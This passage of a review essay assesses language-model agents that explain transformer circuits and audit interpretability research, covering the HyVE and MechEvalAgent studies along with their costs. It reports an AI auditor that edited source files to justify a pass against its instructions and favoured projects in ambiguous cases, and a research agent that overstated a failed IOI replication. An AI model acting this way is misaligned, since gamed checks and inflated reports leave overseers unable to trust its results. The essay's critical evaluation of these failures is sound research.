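Greater-than is absent, presumably because its heads all belong to one group. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

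The measure is useful for choosing between several runs of an agent, since runs vary a lot. It does not test the descriptions, so an agent could score well by grouping the heads well, even if it misnamed all their jobs. It also can't detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, more than its best real run. Two heads in different layers may do the same job with information in different formats, and a swap would then wrongly make them look unrelated. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

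### Circuits that no paper describes

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, left IOI out to avoid memorisation. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components is known. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the role, HyVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total. It then gives the component one of five labels, describes its role in a sentence and states what the whole circuit computes.

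They ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the five labels apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. Calling every MLP a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would get 104 of 163 right, or 64%, without running anything. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

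One of the tasks is to output the share of tokens so far that are "x", as in the X-Proportion model that Miller and colleagues examined. HyVE correctly found that the MLP detects "x". The MLP's output differed strongly between "x" and other tokens, and patching one output in place of the other changed the result almost completely. HyVE also correctly described the attention head as computing a running share, but wrongly reported that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens. The head attends to all earlier tokens equally and averages what the MLP wrote. In another circuit, an agent wrongly reported that a head preserves information at certain positions, when it counts how often a token has occurred.

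These results provide little evidence about connections. HyVE also describes how information flows between components, but Khan and colleagues do not score that description, and the average circuit has fewer than two components. The score for the whole task is also weak evidence, because HyVE sees example inputs and outputs and could infer the task from them. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same material without HyVE's fixed steps, it described the whole task as well as HyVE did on a subset of 31. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 of them and never loaded the model in four.

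The agents had the most trouble testing their hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed roles that followed from their observations. Human raters scored from 0 to 2 whether each planned experiment would test the proposed role. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 1.71, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. One flawed plan was to ablate the averaging head described above and see whether the output changed. A change would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to every token or only to "x".

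Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out reference roles by hand and deliberately included four components that look relevant but hardly matter when removed. Human raters judged the descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

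Gemini had given the best descriptions of the small circuits, but here it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Claude's best result concerned head 16.1. Claude first guessed that this head was the main carrier of the third number, but removing it did no damage. Claude then suggested that the head was a backup and removed two stronger heads first. Removing 16.1 after that caused a large further drop. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in a similar way. This is the most encouraging result in the three studies, because the paper on the addition circuit came out after the models' reported training cutoffs. But it covers only one circuit, and the agent received the list of components in advance.

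### Auditing code and results

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code and checks research that someone else has finished. It receives the code, data, plan and report, then uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions match the results, the code runs, a new run gives the same numbers, and the findings hold on another model or other data. The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

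Bai and colleagues used it on 30 projects. Ten were repositories by human researchers, and the other 20 came from an AI research agent. Half of the agent's projects were on open questions, and the rest were attempts to replicate known work, including IOI, greater-than, induction heads and copy suppression.

In the IOI project, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit. But in the recorded results, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. This failed replication doesn't affect the original circuit's 87%. A reader who trusted the write-up would have counted it as another confirmation of the IOI circuit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have been repeating what it remembered of the published work.

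Catching this error required the recorded output but not a new run of the code. A human reviewer also marked the justification as insufficient, without mentioning the number. The acronym project better shows what running the code adds. The research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model, but the audit got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples. The report did not mention this limit, and the human reviewer found no problem there.

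In total, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, and 51 more. One of the 20 it missed was in a report that presented an effect of +0.13 as an average over several tasks, although the effect came from a single translation task. The count of 51 needs some caution because MechEvalAgent had three runs to find a fault, while each project had one human reviewer. The paper's appendix also gives averages per project that add up to about 137 extra problems, so it is unclear what counts as a problem.

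The AI auditor's verdicts agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. When it lacked the code or permission to run it, agreement fell to about 45%. Most checklist items pass, so an auditor that passed everything would still agree with the reviewers fairly often, and the paper gives no figure that corrects for this. The three reviewers also co-authored the paper. The repeated experiments are not fully independent either, since Bai and colleagues say a fresh session of the same model ran them, and it could make the same mistake twice.

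In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. It also tended to resolve ambiguous cases in the project's favour. The researchers restricted its access to files and tightened the instructions, which mostly stopped the edits. They now treat disagreement between its runs as a sign that a person should look.

### Cost and the remaining human work

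Only Bai and colleagues timed people and agents on the same job:

| Project | Human reviewer | MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by an agent | 1.0 hour | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Open question, by an agent | 2.3 hours | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Human-written repository | 3.35 hours | About an hour |

The agent's times don't include the work of checking its findings. For HyVE, Khan and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.40 per circuit with Gemini, $0.92 with GPT-5.4 and $1.76 with Claude. The Claude estimate is about $0.91 per component. Explaining the 26 IOI heads would cost roughly $24 at that rate, and probably more because GPT-2 small is a larger model. Even then, human review is likely to cost more.

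Language models can take over some of that review. Khan and colleagues measured how well two model judges agreed with two people, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.76 on the role descriptions and 0.80 on the whole task, but only 0.44 on whether an experiment tests its hypothesis. The two people agreed with each other even less on that question (0.37). This judgement matters most for verifying a circuit, and neither model judges nor a single human reviewer can be relied on to make it.

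### Which checks to hand over

Agents are already useful as first auditors. They can run the code, compare the numbers with the write-up and list what doesn't match. A person can usually confirm a mismatch quickly, because it points to a particular number or line of code. An agent's report that everything matches deserves less trust, because the auditor is lenient. Agents should also be suited to re-scoring a circuit with another ablation, for similar reasons, although none of the three studies used them for this.

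Agents can also suggest roles for heads and draft experiments, but a person should check that each experiment ran and that its result could have shown the suggested role to be wrong. I would not yet trust an agent's claim that a circuit is complete or that its heads are connected as described, since none of these studies measured either. Newer models may do better, although *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark on a related kind of interpretability research, still found a similar weakness. Its ten agent set-ups came close to experts at finding features that distinguish concepts, but were far behind at using those features to steer a model's output.

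Famous circuits are a poor test of whether agents can do the re-checking. IOI is in the training data of both the agent and the judge, so an agent may score well without running any experiments. Later researchers also found errors and gaps in the published account of IOI, so an agent can lose points for a correct answer. With a new circuit, an agent has no published account to remember, and its value depends on noticing when a plausible explanation is false. A better test would give the agent a description of an unfamiliar circuit with a deliberate mistake in the description, such as two heads with their roles swapped, and count how often the agent finds the mistake by experiment.
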